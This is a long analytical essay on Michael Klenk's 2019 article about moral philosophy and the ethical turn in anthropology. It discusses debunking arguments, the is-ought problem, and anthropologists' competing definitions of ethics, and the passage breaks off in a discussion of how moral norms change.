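# Michael Klenk on Moral Philosophy and the Ethical Turn in Anthropology

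## The article and the anthropology it reports on

Michael Klenk's *Moral Philosophy and the 'Ethical Turn' in Anthropology* (2019) is a research report in the *Zeitschrift für Ethik und Moralphilosophie*, a German journal of ethics. Klenk wrote it to tell moral philosophers about work that most of them had not read. Since about 2000, a growing number of cultural anthropologists have made morality an explicit subject of study, a movement they call the ethical turn. Philosophers were by then used to taking evidence about morality from neuroscience, biology and psychology, but took hardly any from anthropology.

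Klenk, a metaethicist, worked at Delft University of Technology when the article came out. According to the University of Technology Nuremberg's page *Prof. Dr. Michael Klenk*, he has been a professor of practical philosophy there since 2026.

Klenk brings four questions to the anthropologists' work. What counts as morality? How do moral norms change, and when is a change progress? Is moral relativism true, so that moral judgments are true or false only relative to some framework, such as a culture's? And can a debunking argument show that a moral belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it? These questions belong mostly to metaethics, the part of moral philosophy that covers what moral judgments mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know. Normative ethics is about what people ought to do or what kind of person they ought to be.

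Klenk chose the four because philosophers have often appealed to ethnographic findings in discussing them, and because they require evidence from many cultures about how people interact. The first reason fits relativism much better than debunking, because the debunking arguments he discusses start from claims about the brain and evolution. He leaves out archaeology and evolutionary anthropology because, he says, philosophers already use them.

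Replies to the article are hard to find. Two of the earliest papers to cite it concern technology, and Klenk wrote one of them.

### The ethnographic stance

Ethnography is the detailed study of a group's life, mainly by taking part in it and observing it over a long time. Ethnographers join in as well as watch because they hope to pick up assumptions that people never spell out. Their aim is often called thick description, an account that includes the context of an act and the unstated rules as well as the stated ones. Anthropologists can describe a morality in this way without endorsing it. For example, an anthropologist who reports that a community counts veiling as a virtue is making a true or false claim about the community, which leaves open whether veiling is good.

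Klenk borrows the phrase "ethnographic stance" from Bernard Williams to name the attitude he recommends to philosophers. Williams (1986), in *Reply to Simon Blackburn*, used it for the position of an observer who understands a society's ethical concepts from the inside but does not share them. Such an observer sees how the concepts fit with the way these people explain and describe their world, and also knows that other societies use different concepts. Williams thought moral philosophers were bad at keeping both points in view. Followers of Wittgenstein said a lot about ethical concepts as part of a way of life but dealt very poorly with their variety. Prescriptivists, who treat moral judgments as a kind of prescription for action, could accommodate any amount of variety but said little about the substance of ethical life.

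Klenk describes the stance more loosely than Williams does. He presents it as imaginative understanding that starts from observation, in contrast to most modern moral philosophy, which starts from principles, and he drops the condition that the observer does not share the concepts. That condition mattered to Williams because it raises a philosophical problem. If the locals apply a concept correctly by their own standards but the observer rejects the concept, fieldwork alone cannot settle whether what they say is true. Williams thought philosophers had to explain this situation, while Klenk urges them to read ethnographies. The two aims are compatible, and Williams himself doubted that anyone could understand ethical life through philosophy alone, without history, psychology and the social sciences. But his phrase does not by itself supply the argument for reading anthropology.

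### Why anthropologists came to it late

In the encyclopedia entry *Ethics / morality*, Laidlaw (2017), one of the founders of the ethical turn, holds that, despite the apparent contradiction, anthropologists have been concerned with morality throughout their history and there was no anthropology of ethics until a couple of decades ago.

Critics usually blame Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist whose ideas shaped most European anthropology in the twentieth century, for the neglect of morality as a separate subject. On the common reading, Durkheim held that morality consists of rules of conduct, that society gives the rules their authority, and that individuals adopt them as their own. If so, anyone who has studied how a society enforces its rules has already studied its morality. Freedom, as Laidlaw reads him, is only a matter of how willingly people do what society requires of them. An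 anthropologist who takes this view will mostly overlook people who doubt the values around them, feel torn between two of them, or want to be better than the rules require.

American anthropologists came to much the same view in a different way. Following Franz Boas, they thought of cultures as bounded wholes, each with its own values. Ruth Benedict wrote in 1934 that morality "is a convenient term for socially approved habits".

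The view that morality is only duty may misrepresent Durkheim. Fassin (2014), in *The ethical turn in anthropology*, points out that Durkheim expressly denied it. Durkheim thought that a moral act must also seem desirable to the person who does it, and that it takes effort and involves inner conflict. Fassin grants that neither Durkheim's followers nor his critics read him this way, and their reading is what matters for the history of the discipline. Klenk correctly refers at one point to a "common reception" of Durkheim, but elsewhere presents the cruder view as Durkheim's own.

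Another cause, Klenk says, is that many anthropologists believed it morally wrong to judge, or even describe, another culture's moral code. The objection to judging is plausible, but the objection to describing cannot have had much influence, because throughout the century anthropologists went on describing the duties of kin and the way witchcraft accusations enforce moral values. They seldom asked what made any of this moral. The philosopher Abraham Edel complained in 1962 that they took morality for granted, invoking it at will without analysing it.

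Edel was one of several people who tried to change this. Laidlaw lists eighteen works from between 1932 and 1999, many of them by philosophers, that called for closer attention to ethics. In his judgment, none started a sustained debate.

### What changed

Laidlaw's own complaint did find an audience. In *For An Anthropology Of Ethics And Freedom*, Laidlaw (2002) argued that anthropologists could not have a developed study of ethics without also taking an interest in freedom. He illustrated this with Jainism, an Indian religion with a strong ascetic tradition, in which renouncers and lay people both take on demanding practices of confession and penance. Because Jains have learned to respect these practices, a Durkheimian would see them as doing what their group requires, whereas Laidlaw saw them as willingly working on themselves. Michael Lambek and James Faubion published their own programmes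 at about the same time, independently of him and of each other.

Books soon followed. Joel Robbins wrote about a people in Papua New Guinea who had converted to Pentecostal Christianity, Saba Mahmood about women in Cairo's Islamic piety movement, and Charles Hirschkind about Egyptians who listen to sermons on cassette. General accounts and handbooks came next: Jarrett Zigon's introduction in 2008, Fassin's *Companion to Moral Anthropology* in 2012, Laidlaw's *The Subject of Virtue* in 2014, Webb Keane's *Ethical Life* in 2016, and a handbook of more than nine hundred pages in 2023.

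In 2014 Fassin called the anthropology of ethics one of the fastest-growing fields in anthropology. Klenk cites him but calls it the fastest-growing subfield. Neither gives a count. Interest in the subject has lasted. Vorhölter (2023), in *Ethical Endeavours*, reviewed the articles that the main English-language journals of European anthropology published in 2022 and found that ethics was one of their key themes. Assessments of the ethical turn from 2025 and 2026 are scarce.

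The anthropologists of the ethical turn do not share a theory. They draw on Aristotle, Michel Foucault's late writings about how people shape themselves, and the philosophy of ordinary language, among other sources. Klenk therefore defines the movement by two approaches it left behind, Durkheim's picture of morality as external rules and what Klenk calls the comparative list account. In the latter, an ethnographer lists the actions, things and character traits that a society approves or condemns, and compares the list with what "we" approve and condemn. Montaigne's essay on cannibals is an early and rather anecdotal example, in which another people approves of a practice that we abhor.

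Klenk has two main complaints about such lists. First, a bare comparison does not explain why the difference arises, and the things compared may not be comparable, since a word or an act may mean something else in its own setting. Second, the lists lean towards what is permitted or obligatory and towards judgments that a whole society backs, so they would miss a person's private struggle to become more patient.

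These are fair points against Montaigne, but the category is loose. Klenk also includes Edward Westermarck's large comparative studies, Kenneth Read's work on ideas of the person in Papua New Guinea and Richard Brandt's book on the Hopi. He admits that the better examples did look for the causes of moral differences, but criticises them for being vague about what they were comparing or for generalising too quickly. A careful enough comparison could avoid both faults.

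### What philosophers might get from it

Klenk gives philosophers two general reasons to take an interest in this anthropology. The first is that ethnographies can show whether people in other societies share the intuitions philosophers rely on. Moral philosophers regularly test a theory by asking what "we" would say about a case, and treat the answer as evidence about what goodness or rightness is. If the people consulted all come from one kind of society, their answers may reveal only that society's concept of goodness. Klenk quotes a complaint that Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton made in 1992, that too many moral philosophers were content to "invent their psychology or anthropology from scratch".

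The second reason concerns subject matter. Klenk borrows the philosopher Owen Flanagan's observation that practical ethics seems to be about abortion, euthanasia, genetic enhancement and runaway trolleys. These problems are serious when they arise, but most people do not face them on most days. Anthropologists have studied everyday activities, such as ordering coffee and dressing for work, that may also have an ethical side.

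The first reason is stronger. How often something happens does not determine its moral importance, and how much ethics there is at a coffee counter depends on how broadly one defines ethics, which is one of Klenk's four questions. The two reasons also involve different uses of anthropology. Checking intuitions requires evidence that bears on questions philosophers already have, whereas attention to everyday life would let anthropologists change the questions. Klenk concedes, quoting John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, that ethnographers "don't always ask the questions philosophers want answered", which makes their work harder to use as a check on intuitions.

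### The quarrel Klenk sets aside

Klenk presents the ethical turn as a purely descriptive project. In a footnote he cites Fassin's 2012 *Companion* on genital mutilation and forced marriage. On Fassin's account, the moral anthropologist studies the moral positions of all sides, without condemning these practices or denouncing the feminists who fight them as imperialists. Fassin wrote that "a moral anthropology has no moralizing project". Klenk makes this point because anthropologists have often taken up moral causes. Carrithers (2005), in *Anthropology as a Moral Science of Possibilities*, even argued that reflection on fieldwork itself supports some basic standards, such as trust and acceptance of other people's worth.

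The anthropologists Kapferer and Gold, in their *Introduction* to the collection *Moral Anthropology: A Critique* (2018), argue that these declarations of neutrality conceal a moralism. They argue that Laidlaw, Lambek and Veena Das work within the terms of Western liberal philosophy, above all its idea of freedom, and so help to spread Western values while claiming only to study other people's. They see little new in the results, because Max Gluckman had been studying since the 1940s how everyday crises call people's taken-for-granted values into question. They also think proponents of the ethical turn neglect politics and economics, including the forces that made ethics such a popular subject. In their view, talk of humanitarianism and ethics belongs to the same global order whose damage it is meant to repair.

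Bell (2018), in *Moral anthropology and apriori enunciations*, a chapter of the same book, criticizes Fassin in particular. Fassin holds that anthropologists always take up a moral position in choosing what to study, and ought to reflect on it. Bell says this is already a normative claim. She suspects the choice often has a plainer explanation, since projects on violence and suffering attract grants more easily than those on kinship or myth.

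Klenk cites the Kapferer and Gold volume twice. One citation is for questions internal to anthropology, which he puts aside. The other, strangely, is in a list of works that set out the research programme of moral anthropology, even though the book attacks that programme.

Defenders have answered some of these criticisms. In *Moral anthropology*, Van Dinther (2020) replies to the general complaint that nobody can study morals without moralising. She observes that critics aim mostly at Fassin and Nancy Scheper-Hughes and ignore how much the approaches differ. Her own work is on embodied moralities, and it need not lead to preaching or advocacy. In *Scaling up in times of crisis*, a largely favourable review of the critics' book, Lindfors (2018) finds that one chapter attacks straw men and notes that none of the contributors claims to be a moral anthropologist.

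Kapferer and Gold also accuse the movement of trying to redefine the whole discipline. Lambek, Das and colleagues had already disowned that ambition in *Four Lectures on Ethics* (first published in 2015). Laidlaw is harder to defend against this charge, because his entry describes the new work as a fairly radical rethinking of the fundamentals of anthropological theory. He is merely impatient with the economic explanation, because people have lately blamed neoliberalism for nearly everything and so it means little that they blame it for this movement too.

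Klenk says that the field's novelty and its place within anthropology are of no inherent interest for moral philosophy, and he is right. Whether Gluckman anticipated the field has no bearing on whether Mahmood described Cairo accurately, and the source of a grant usually has none either. The charge about Western terms does matter to philosophers, because Klenk's first reason for reading these books is to check "our" intuitions. If ethnographers start from Aristotle and Foucault and then report that people everywhere cultivate their characters, their reports are a less independent check than they seem.

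The choice of cases makes this worse. Fassin, who is not hostile to the field, remarked that most of its ethnographies have a religious background, where people are already engaged in deliberate moral exercises, and that ethics is much harder to isolate in ordinary settings. The findings may still be right, but a philosopher has to ask how much of each one the ethnographer found in the field and how much came from the ethnographer's reading. Martin Holbraad's working rule, in the critics' volume, would help. He proposes using the variety of the ethnographic material to unsettle the framework, instead of following the usual practice of settling on a framework first and then applying it.

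## What facts about moral life can show in ethics

Philosophers disagree about how much even a perfectly accurate ethnography can contribute to ethics. Sceptics think it contributes very little, because no statement of fact settles what anyone ought to do. Klenk thinks it can contribute a good deal if we already accept some additional premise. Some anthropologists and philosophers go further, holding that describing moral life is itself a way of doing moral philosophy, or that it gives rise to moral standards.

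### The sceptics

The sceptics start from the is-ought problem, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. No conclusion about how things ought to be follows from premises that are only about how things are. Klenk accepts this in the opening lines of the 2019 article, where he notes that social norms may create inequality between men and women, but it does not follow that anyone should accept those norms. People often call the mistake the "naturalistic fallacy". Hopster and Klenk observe in *Why Metaethics Needs Empirical Moral Psychology* (2020) that G. E. Moore, who coined that phrase in 1903, was making a different point. Moore claimed that goodness is a simple property that cannot be analysed in terms of other properties.

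Some philosophers have tried to derive an "ought" from an "is" anyway. Kauppinen (2014), in *Ethics and Empirical Psychology*, criticises an attempt by Jesse Prinz. Prinz holds that the word "ought" expresses a prescriptive sentiment, roughly a feeling in favour of doing something. If Smith has such a sentiment towards giving to charity, then according to Prinz the sentence "Smith ought to give to charity" is true, and so Smith has an obligation to give. Kauppinen replies that anyone who utters the sentence expresses their own sentiment, so Smith's feelings are irrelevant. Prinz could add that it is correct to feel this way about giving to charity, but then one of his premises is a claim about what people ought to feel.

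The argument of Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, is harder to dismiss because it can include a moral premise. It concerns the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Many people think it is acceptable to divert the trolley but not to push the person. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome, can cite such judgments in support of their view. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have to explain them away.

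Greene used brain scans and reaction times to argue that characteristically deontological judgments come mainly from quick emotional responses. These responses react to whether the harm involves personal force, such as a push. His argument then runs:

- **Descriptive premise:** Characteristically deontological judgments about these cases come from emotional responses to the use of personal force.
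- **Moral premise:** Whether someone uses personal force makes no moral difference.
- **Conclusion:** We ought to distrust these judgments, and a moral theory that rests on them loses their support.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argued that such arguments face a dilemma. Some appeal to the emotional or evolved processes behind deontological intuitions, but they need a further reason to think that these processes lead people astray. A bad feeling about pushing someone off a bridge might be a good sign that it is wrong. Others rely on the claim that personal force is morally irrelevant, which no experiment can establish. As Königs (2018) puts it, the neuroscience is superfluous on the reading of Greene that Berker finds most promising. Greene has since modified the argument and tried to show that his data matter.

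His answer, which Kauppinen largely accepts, is that we can be surprised to learn what our judgments respond to. Hardly anyone, including deontologists, wants to defend the claim that personal force matters morally. If so, only the descriptive premise is new information.

The sceptics are right that the conclusion needs the moral premise. They are less convincing when they say that this premise matters more, because the conclusion needs the descriptive premise just as much. Some of the most damaging objections to Greene are empirical, and they could not damage his argument if it did not depend on facts. Kauppinen cites a study by Guy Kahane and colleagues of cases in which the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one, such as telling the truth to a murderer at the door. In those cases, the deontological answers took more conscious effort. Effort seems to go with overriding an intuition,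 whichever theory the intuition supports.

Berker's point about neuroscience in particular is stronger. The argument depends on which features of a case sway people, and researchers can often find that out by changing the case and asking them again. This helps anthropologists, because the argument gives no reason to prefer brain scans to fieldwork.

### Klenk's middle view

In *Charting Moral Psychology's Significance for Bioethics*, Klenk (2020) accepts the sceptics' conclusion about normative ethics for the sake of argument, though he says its validity deserves more discussion. He argues that it does not carry over to bioethics. Philosophers who work on normative ethics are supposed to scrutinise moral premises, so an argument that takes one for granted does not address their question. Bioethicists have to help people reach decisions, and they nearly always start from some framework of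 principles, rules or virtues. If that framework requires them to obey the law, new information about what the law forbids changes what they ought to do.

Within such a framework, Klenk finds four uses for empirical work:

- It can establish the facts of a case, such as how far nurses actually respect patients' autonomy.
- It can expose hidden influences on moral judgment that the framework does not allow.
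- It can show how to put a decision into practice effectively.
- It can give reason to revise one part of the framework while the rest stays fixed.

Klenk's example of revision is patient autonomy. On a strong interpretation of autonomy, all patients prefer to make every decision themselves. Research on patients and care suggested otherwise, which gave bioethicists reason to abandon that interpretation. They could do so because they still held the principle that one should respect patients' own preferences about how much to decide. Without that principle, a bioethicist could have accepted the findings and still told reluctant patients to decide for themselves.

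Klenk writes about moral psychology, but a footnote counts some anthropology as part of it and cites Webb Keane's *Ethical Life*. Ethnographic findings can therefore play the same role. Someone might believe that people should be free to live by ideals they have chosen, and also that no woman who veils is free in this way. Saba Mahmood's account of women in Cairo who veil as part of a deliberate effort to become pious gives this person a reason to drop the claim about veiling, but only because he or she still holds the principle about chosen ideals.

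Readers of the 2019 article might hope for more than this. Klenk's argument depends on bioethicists being entitled to take a framework for granted, and he grants the sceptics that moral philosophers are not. But moral philosophers can still draw conditional conclusions of the form "if you accept this principle, you should give up that one", and a good deal of normative ethics consists of those. Klenk also allows for a broader conception of normative ethics that includes learning how to do what one ought to do.

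It is harder to argue for revising a whole moral framework, because if every moral belief is in question, none can serve as a premise. The argument instead needs a premise about when beliefs are justified. Evolutionary debunking arguments have this form. Evolution shaped our moral judgments because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If that has nothing to do with moral truth, the judgments would be true only by coincidence, and so, the argument goes, we ought to give them up.

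The last step assumes that people should abandon a belief when they learn that its origin has no connection with its truth, and philosophers disagree about that. Kauppinen describes two influential accounts of how a belief can be justified without reasoning. On the first, the belief must come from a process that reliably tracks the truth, whether or not the believer knows this. On the second, it is enough that the belief seems true to the believer and that they have no sufficient reason to doubt it. If debunkers adopt the first account, they have to show that evolution did not reliably lead people to moral truths, which is difficult without relying on some moral beliefs. Those who adopt the second have to show that an evolutionary explanation is a sufficient reason for doubt, which is the claim already in dispute.

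Some debunkers appeal to parsimony, arguing that if psychology can explain why people hold a moral belief without mentioning moral facts, we have no reason to think such facts exist. Klenk replies that this too is a claim about what we should believe, and that it is far from settled. He thinks bioethicists need a canon of basic principles about justified belief before they can use such arguments, but he leaves open how they could develop one without drifting away from practical work. Moral philosophers have less excuse to avoid the question, since their only difficulty is that the premise is disputed.

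### A premise about moral experience

Klenk is more confident in metaethics. Hopster and Klenk argue that philosophers need empirical work, if only to check the premises they already use. Their test case is a debunking argument by the philosopher Michael Ruse. Ruse claims that people commonly experience morality as objective, as making demands that hold whatever anyone wants, and he explains this experience by evolution. On his account, we cooperate better if we take moral demands to be binding, because we would ignore them if we thought they were only preferences. He then compares two worlds that differ only in that one contains an objective morality. People in both would think and act in the same ways, so Ruse concludes that objective morality is redundant and that our belief in it is an illusion.

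Most critics have attacked the step from "redundant" to "illusory", but Hopster and Klenk attack the claim about experience. Psychologists have presented people with moral statements and asked whether each is true or false, and whether two people who disagree about it could both be right. Someone who thinks that the statement is true or false, and that one side must be mistaken, counts as treating the issue as objective. The answers vary between people, and the same person treats some moral issues as objective and others not. The answers are also fairly easy to shift. When Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave undergraduates false figures for how many fellow students agreed with them about a moral statement, those who saw low figures were less likely to regard it as objective.

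Hopster and Klenk add their own pilot study, in which 21 people recruited online rated 35 statements, mostly on moral issues. Participants tended to treat an issue as more objective when they thought it more important. Hopster and Klenk say that this is a correlation and by no means conclusive, and such a small sample could hardly support a stronger claim. The case against Ruse does not depend on this study.

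The evidence shows that Ruse's premise is too broad, but he could retreat to a narrower one, that evolution explains the experience of objectivity wherever people have it. Hopster and Klenk in effect help him do this by suggesting that people present an issue as objective to signal that they will not back down, which forces bystanders to take sides. That looks more like a repair of Ruse's argument than a refutation, and even if his argument failed, that would not be evidence that morality is objective. The participants were also undergraduates and online workers, a narrow sample for testing a claim about people in general. Ethnographers could help here, since they see how people in other places handle moral disagreement as it arises.

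A more philosophical objection is that although such data show that people think of morality in different ways, they cannot settle which way a philosopher should adopt. Hopster and Klenk reply that one can check a premise without choosing a concept, and this seems right. They also defend the more ambitious claim that philosophers who want to replace a vague everyday concept with a more precise one must first know what the everyday concept is like. The replacement, they add, should fit what we know about the evolution of morality. They admit that psychology does not provide an algorithm for choosing a concept.

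The ambitious claim is less well supported. Kauppinen argues that surveys are weak evidence even about everyday concepts, because people speak loosely, misapply concepts they share, or let other concerns affect their answers. For example, Fenian activists tried to blow up a prison wall and killed people nearby, and in 1868 a jury convicted them of murder, which implies intent. The jurors probably wanted to blame them, so the verdict is poor evidence of the ordinary concept of intention. As for evolution, a philosopher who believes in objective moral truths can accept that moral judgment evolved and still prefer the concept that Hopster and Klenk find unfruitful.

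### Description as moral philosophy

The sceptics and Klenk both treat facts about moral life as possible premises. Carrithers instead looked for moral guidance in how anthropologists learn such facts. He asked whether they could say anything, as anthropologists, about the war the American government had begun in Iraq. Their training seems to make this difficult, because students of anthropology learn to see their own values as one possibility among many. Even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights can start to look like the opinion of some North Atlantic liberals at the end of the Second World War.

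Carrithers draws on fieldwork to argue for a position he sums up as "cultural relativism, yes, but moral relativism, no". Ethnographers learn what people value by forming relationships with them, which requires trust, forbearance and a sense of the other person's worth. Such relationships can survive large differences. Carrithers got on very well with a Jain friend in the Indian city of Kolhapur who drew diagrams to show him that the world was basically flat. He compares the skill of forming these relationships to playing jazz, in which musicians improvise but listeners can still tell whether they do it well. People acquire this skill as they grow up and can use it with complete strangers, so he thinks its standards do not belong to any single culture.

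The argument does show that ethnographers have to win people's trust if they want to learn much. But it does not easily yield a standard for people who have no wish to learn from others, or who only need to seem trustworthy, as a confidence trickster does. One of Carrithers's best examples has the same problem. A German psychiatrist refused to take part in a Nazi programme to sterilise people with mental disabilities. When her superior told her that the patients were not like her, she answered that many people were not like her, and that he was the first of them. Carrithers sees this as a moral improvisation, with no appeal to a common humanity. But her superior had presumably grown up with ordinary social skills too, and judging that she used hers well and he did not requires a standard that the skills do not provide.

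Eriksen and Hämäläinen, in *Moral Change in Philosophy and Anthropology*, think the familiar contrast between descriptive anthropologists and normative philosophers is too simple. In their view, every description relies on some ideal of good description, and marking off one part of life as "moral" expresses a normative commitment, because calling a concern moral often gives it special importance. Lillehammer (2023), in *Moral and Political Philosophy*, likewise says that description and evaluation are likely to become entangled in practice. For instance, an interpreter may assume that the people being studied are broadly reasonable or good, because this assumption helps predict their behavior or makes them seem less exotic to a biased outsider.

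Ideals of good description, such as accuracy and fairness, contribute little to ethics, because they guide how an ethnographer writes about forced marriage but leave open whether it is wrong. What ethnographers count as moral is more important. If their idea of morality is too narrow, they will fail to record things that matter, and the omission will not appear as a false premise in anyone's argument.

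In *The Question of 'Moral Engines'*, Dyring, Mattingly and Louw object to an arrangement in which anthropologists supply thick descriptions and strange facts and philosophers do the analysis. Klenk comes close to this arrangement when he promises philosophers useful data. Dyring and colleagues want anthropologists and philosophers to do both jobs, and to ask together what drives people to see their lives in ethical terms at all. They emphasize situations in which people's own words fail to capture what they are going through. Researchers' concepts may fail there too, and they think philosophers have most to learn from these situations.

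This is a good reason not to judge ethnography only by the premises it supplies. The is-ought problem is about deriving "ought" statements from "is" statements, and much of moral philosophy consists in finding the terms in which to make such statements. An ethnography can introduce a concept or a way to live that philosophers had not considered, and this doesn't require deriving an "ought" from anything. But Williams's observer would still need a reason to adopt or reject the locals' concepts, however full the description. Description can therefore be part of moral philosophy, but it does not replace moral argument.

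### Trolleys and everyday life

In the 2019 article, Klenk makes one attempt to use ethnography against debunking arguments. He says the ethical turn may affect their normative premise, the claim about how people ought to form moral judgments. His main example is again the trolley problem. People's answers are swayed by seemingly irrelevant influences, such as the order in which they read the cases, which suggests that moral judgment is unreliable. Klenk responds that anthropologists have found ethics in a much wider range of situations. Dilemmas may be atypical of ethics, and if so, we can learn little from the experiments about moral judgment in general.

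This response is reasonable, but it concerns a different premise. The wider range of situations casts doubt on the assumption that people judge in everyday life as they do in dilemmas, which is a factual generalisation. No ethnographer has suggested that the order of the cases is morally relevant.

Even as an objection to the generalisation, this is incomplete, because everyday situations may differ from dilemmas while people's judgments about both are subject to the same kinds of influence. Klenk's paper on bioethics has an everyday example, giving to charity. People seem more willing to give money to help an identified patient than to give it to a hospital, and several philosophers have argued that this difference has no moral significance in itself. The paper also refers to Klenk's meta-analysis of situational factors in sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person must die to save several.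 Such a study can show how strongly a factor sways people's answers to dilemmas, but researchers would have to compare those answers with other kinds of judgment to show whether the factor matters elsewhere.

The response is even weaker against Greene's argument about deontology. Greene needs to show only that the judgments supporting deontology are unreliable, and deontologists do appeal to cases like the push from the bridge. He also agrees that trolley dilemmas are unlike everyday life. He expects our emotional responses to go wrong in unfamiliar situations, because they evolved to deal with violence at close quarters.

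Klenk briefly mentions a better example. Some debunkers attack moral rationalism, the view that moral judgment depends on reasoning, by pointing to evidence that people judge quickly and without conscious thought. A rationalist can answer that reasoning need not produce each judgment, as long as people would endorse their judgments on reflection. Here ethnography does bear on the normative premise. The Egyptians who listen to cassette sermons in Charles Hirschkind's study have chosen to train themselves to respond without deliberation, so their automatic responses are supported by reflection.

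The responses may still be unreliable. Kauppinen rejects the idea that good moral intuitions are like those of chess masters or experienced nurses. Such experts learn from prompt and unequivocal feedback. A nurse who misjudges a baby's condition can soon see that the baby is not improving, while someone who makes a moral mistake may only hear that other people disagree, and those people may be wrong. Years of listening to sermons could make a person's responses more consistent without making them more accurate.

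## What counts as moral, and how moral norms change

An ethnographer studying a community's morality has to decide what to record, but philosophers have no agreed definition of morality to guide that choice. Some identify moral judgments by their form, such as the mental process behind them, and others by their content. Klenk notes that both kinds of criterion are controversial. He finds two main approaches among the anthropologists of the ethical turn. One locates ethics in the work people do on themselves, and the other in their everyday dealings with each other.

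### Working on oneself

The women Saba Mahmood studied in Cairo wore veils and ran religious classes and prayer meetings. They hoped to become so disposed to obey God that they would no longer have to think about it. Mahmood therefore describes ethics as a non-deliberative aspect of a person's character.

Jarrett Zigon defines morality as unreflective habit and keeps the word "ethics" for the rare occasions when habit fails and people have to think about what to do. He calls such an occasion a "moral breakdown". For example, someone who has never thought much about honesty may have to when she notices that she could cheat and get away with it. She deliberates so that she can return to acting out of habit.

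James Laidlaw, by contrast, counts a practice as ethics only if it involves reflection and aims at making oneself into a certain kind of person. The goals and techniques differ between societies, because people find them in their own culture. His view builds on Michel Foucault's idea that people can stand back from their own conduct, make it an object of knowledge, and act to change themselves.

Laidlaw and Mahmood are closer than they seem. As Laidlaw points out, a woman who willingly submits to a norm must first have been able to choose it, even if she eventually loses that ability once she fully submits. Laidlaw disagrees more deeply with Zigon. For Zigon, a man whose kindness is pure habit is a model of morality, but he is not yet doing anything that Laidlaw would call ethics.

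Klenk observes that these definitions are mostly guides to what fieldworkers should look for, such as ideals of character instead of written rules. They leave open whether character is all of morality or only part of it. He recommends treating it as a part, partly because he thinks the case for virtue ethics in this literature relies on a caricature of rival theories. Laidlaw's 2014 book, for example, presents deontology and utilitarianism as lacking an empirical basis and demanding too much rationality of people.

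Klenk also thinks these anthropologists overlook reasoning about costs and benefits, which Robert Jackall found among corporate managers. For instance, a manager might weigh whether to cultivate a colleague who could be useful later. Klenk says we could equally describe the manager as asking what kind of person to be or what to do. Anyone who dismisses the calculation as amoral has already assumed a definition of morality.

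That last point is right, but the example gives utilitarianism little support. A utilitarian counts the welfare of everyone affected, and this manager seems to be counting only his own advantage, which most people would call prudence. Klenk's choice of example is odd, since he also complains that the anthropologists cannot tell morality from prudence.

Laidlaw has a better reason for starting from virtue ethics. Deontologists and consequentialists argue mostly from abstract principles, which are hard to connect with fieldwork. Virtue ethicists pay close attention to the words a particular society uses for character and conduct, much as ethnographers do. This makes virtue ethics convenient for anthropologists, but it is not evidence that virtue ethics is true.

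### Judging one another

Anthropologists of ordinary ethics draw on philosophers such as J. L. Austin, who analysed everyday language but did no fieldwork among its speakers. Michael Lambek defines ethics as evaluation by shared criteria, which acts and rituals establish. Once someone has made a promise, for example, other people can judge whether she keeps it. The criteria are public, so whether something is ethical does not depend on any one person's opinion.

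Veena Das looks for ethics in small things, such as the gestures, hints and winks through which people convey judgments about what is appropriate. Punjabi women she studied in Old Delhi thought it inappropriate to bother their husbands with their quarrels from that day, and they followed this norm without first appealing to any principle.

As Laidlaw explains, Lambek and Das believe that one cannot separate an action from the concepts that make it the action it is. Even habitual conduct is therefore open to judgment, and they conclude that ethics is present in all human action. Critics worry that this equates ethics with social life in general, the mistake in Durkheim that the ethical turn was supposed to correct. Das is also suspicious of claims about an extraordinary or transcendent good, including those made for formal projects of self-improvement, and says we should not look for ethics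 there. Taken strictly, this would exclude much of what the women Mahmood studied were doing. Some critics object that Das has decided in advance that only things she approves of count as ethics.

Webb Keane gives a more detailed account using the idea of an ethical affordance, which he defines as an opportunity that an experience offers people to evaluate themselves, others or their circumstances. People don't have to take the opportunity, just as they don't have to sit on a chair. On the Indonesian island of Sumba, people take a damaged gift as a sign of bad intentions, while a Western observer would see an accident. A swaggering walk looks uncivil in an office but strong on a Manhattan street where people sell drugs.

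Keane's one firm condition for being an ethical subject is that a person must be able to read others' intentions and see themselves from another person's point of view. He relies on psychologists for the claim that healthy children have these abilities innately.

Mattingly, in *Accounting for oneself and other ethical acts*, a 2016 comment on Keane's book, objects that this excludes people whom psychologists may have misjudged. She cites a conversation that the anthropologist Olga Solomon recorded between a nine-year-old autistic girl and her mother. The girl had become fond of a therapy dog, and explained that her own dog was angry because she never wanted to play with him. Solomon found that autistic children could take another's perspective at home even when they did not show it in tests. The girl's explanation is a good reason not to use laboratory tests to decide who counts as an ethical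 subject, though one conversation can't settle what autistic people are able to do.

### Morality and manners

Klenk's main objection is that these definitions are too broad. People commonly distinguish moral norms from laws, etiquette and the rules of a sports club. Keeping quiet about a quarrel in Old Delhi might be a moral matter or a matter of good manners, and Lambek and Das cannot say which because they equate ethics with evaluation in general. Keane says that things become ethical in particular social settings, but he does not explain why one sign acquires ethical meaning and another does not.

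The best reply is that the boundary may itself be set locally. Keane suggests that if ethics has any unity, it comes from a social process rather than from a property all ethical things share. If so, ethnographers should record where people draw the boundary instead of applying their own. Klenk answers that anyone who sees no rational basis for the distinction must explain why so many people, not only philosophers, mistakenly draw it.

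This is a fair demand on someone who thinks the distinction is an illusion, but Keane doesn't have to think that. If a society creates the distinction, its members aren't mistaken in drawing it, just as they aren't mistaken in driving on the left. Keane's problem arises when he compares societies. To say that two societies separate morality from manners in different places, he needs some idea of what makes both distinctions about morality, and Klenk is right that the anthropologists haven't provided one.

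### How people come to question a norm

People take most moral norms for granted. Klenk reads the anthropologists as offering several hypotheses about how people come to debate these norms.

In Zigon's account, morality has three sources: institutions such as churches and corporations, public discourse, and people's own ingrained habits. Conflict between these can cause a breakdown. The person then thinks about what to do, finds a response, and repeats it until it becomes a new habit. Klenk objects that people in this account reason alone and only react to changed circumstances, rather than setting out to change norms.

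Lambek gives other people a larger role. He thinks criteria become apparent during rituals, and that a ritual can change which criteria apply. The Tsembaga Maring of highland Papua New Guinea begin both war and peace with rituals, and they judge an act of aggression differently depending on whether they are at war or at peace. Klenk says this shows how criteria change but doesn't explain why those criteria arose. It may not even show how criteria change, because the Maring seem to be switching between two sets of criteria they already have, as a country does when it declares war. Their morality could stay the same throughout.

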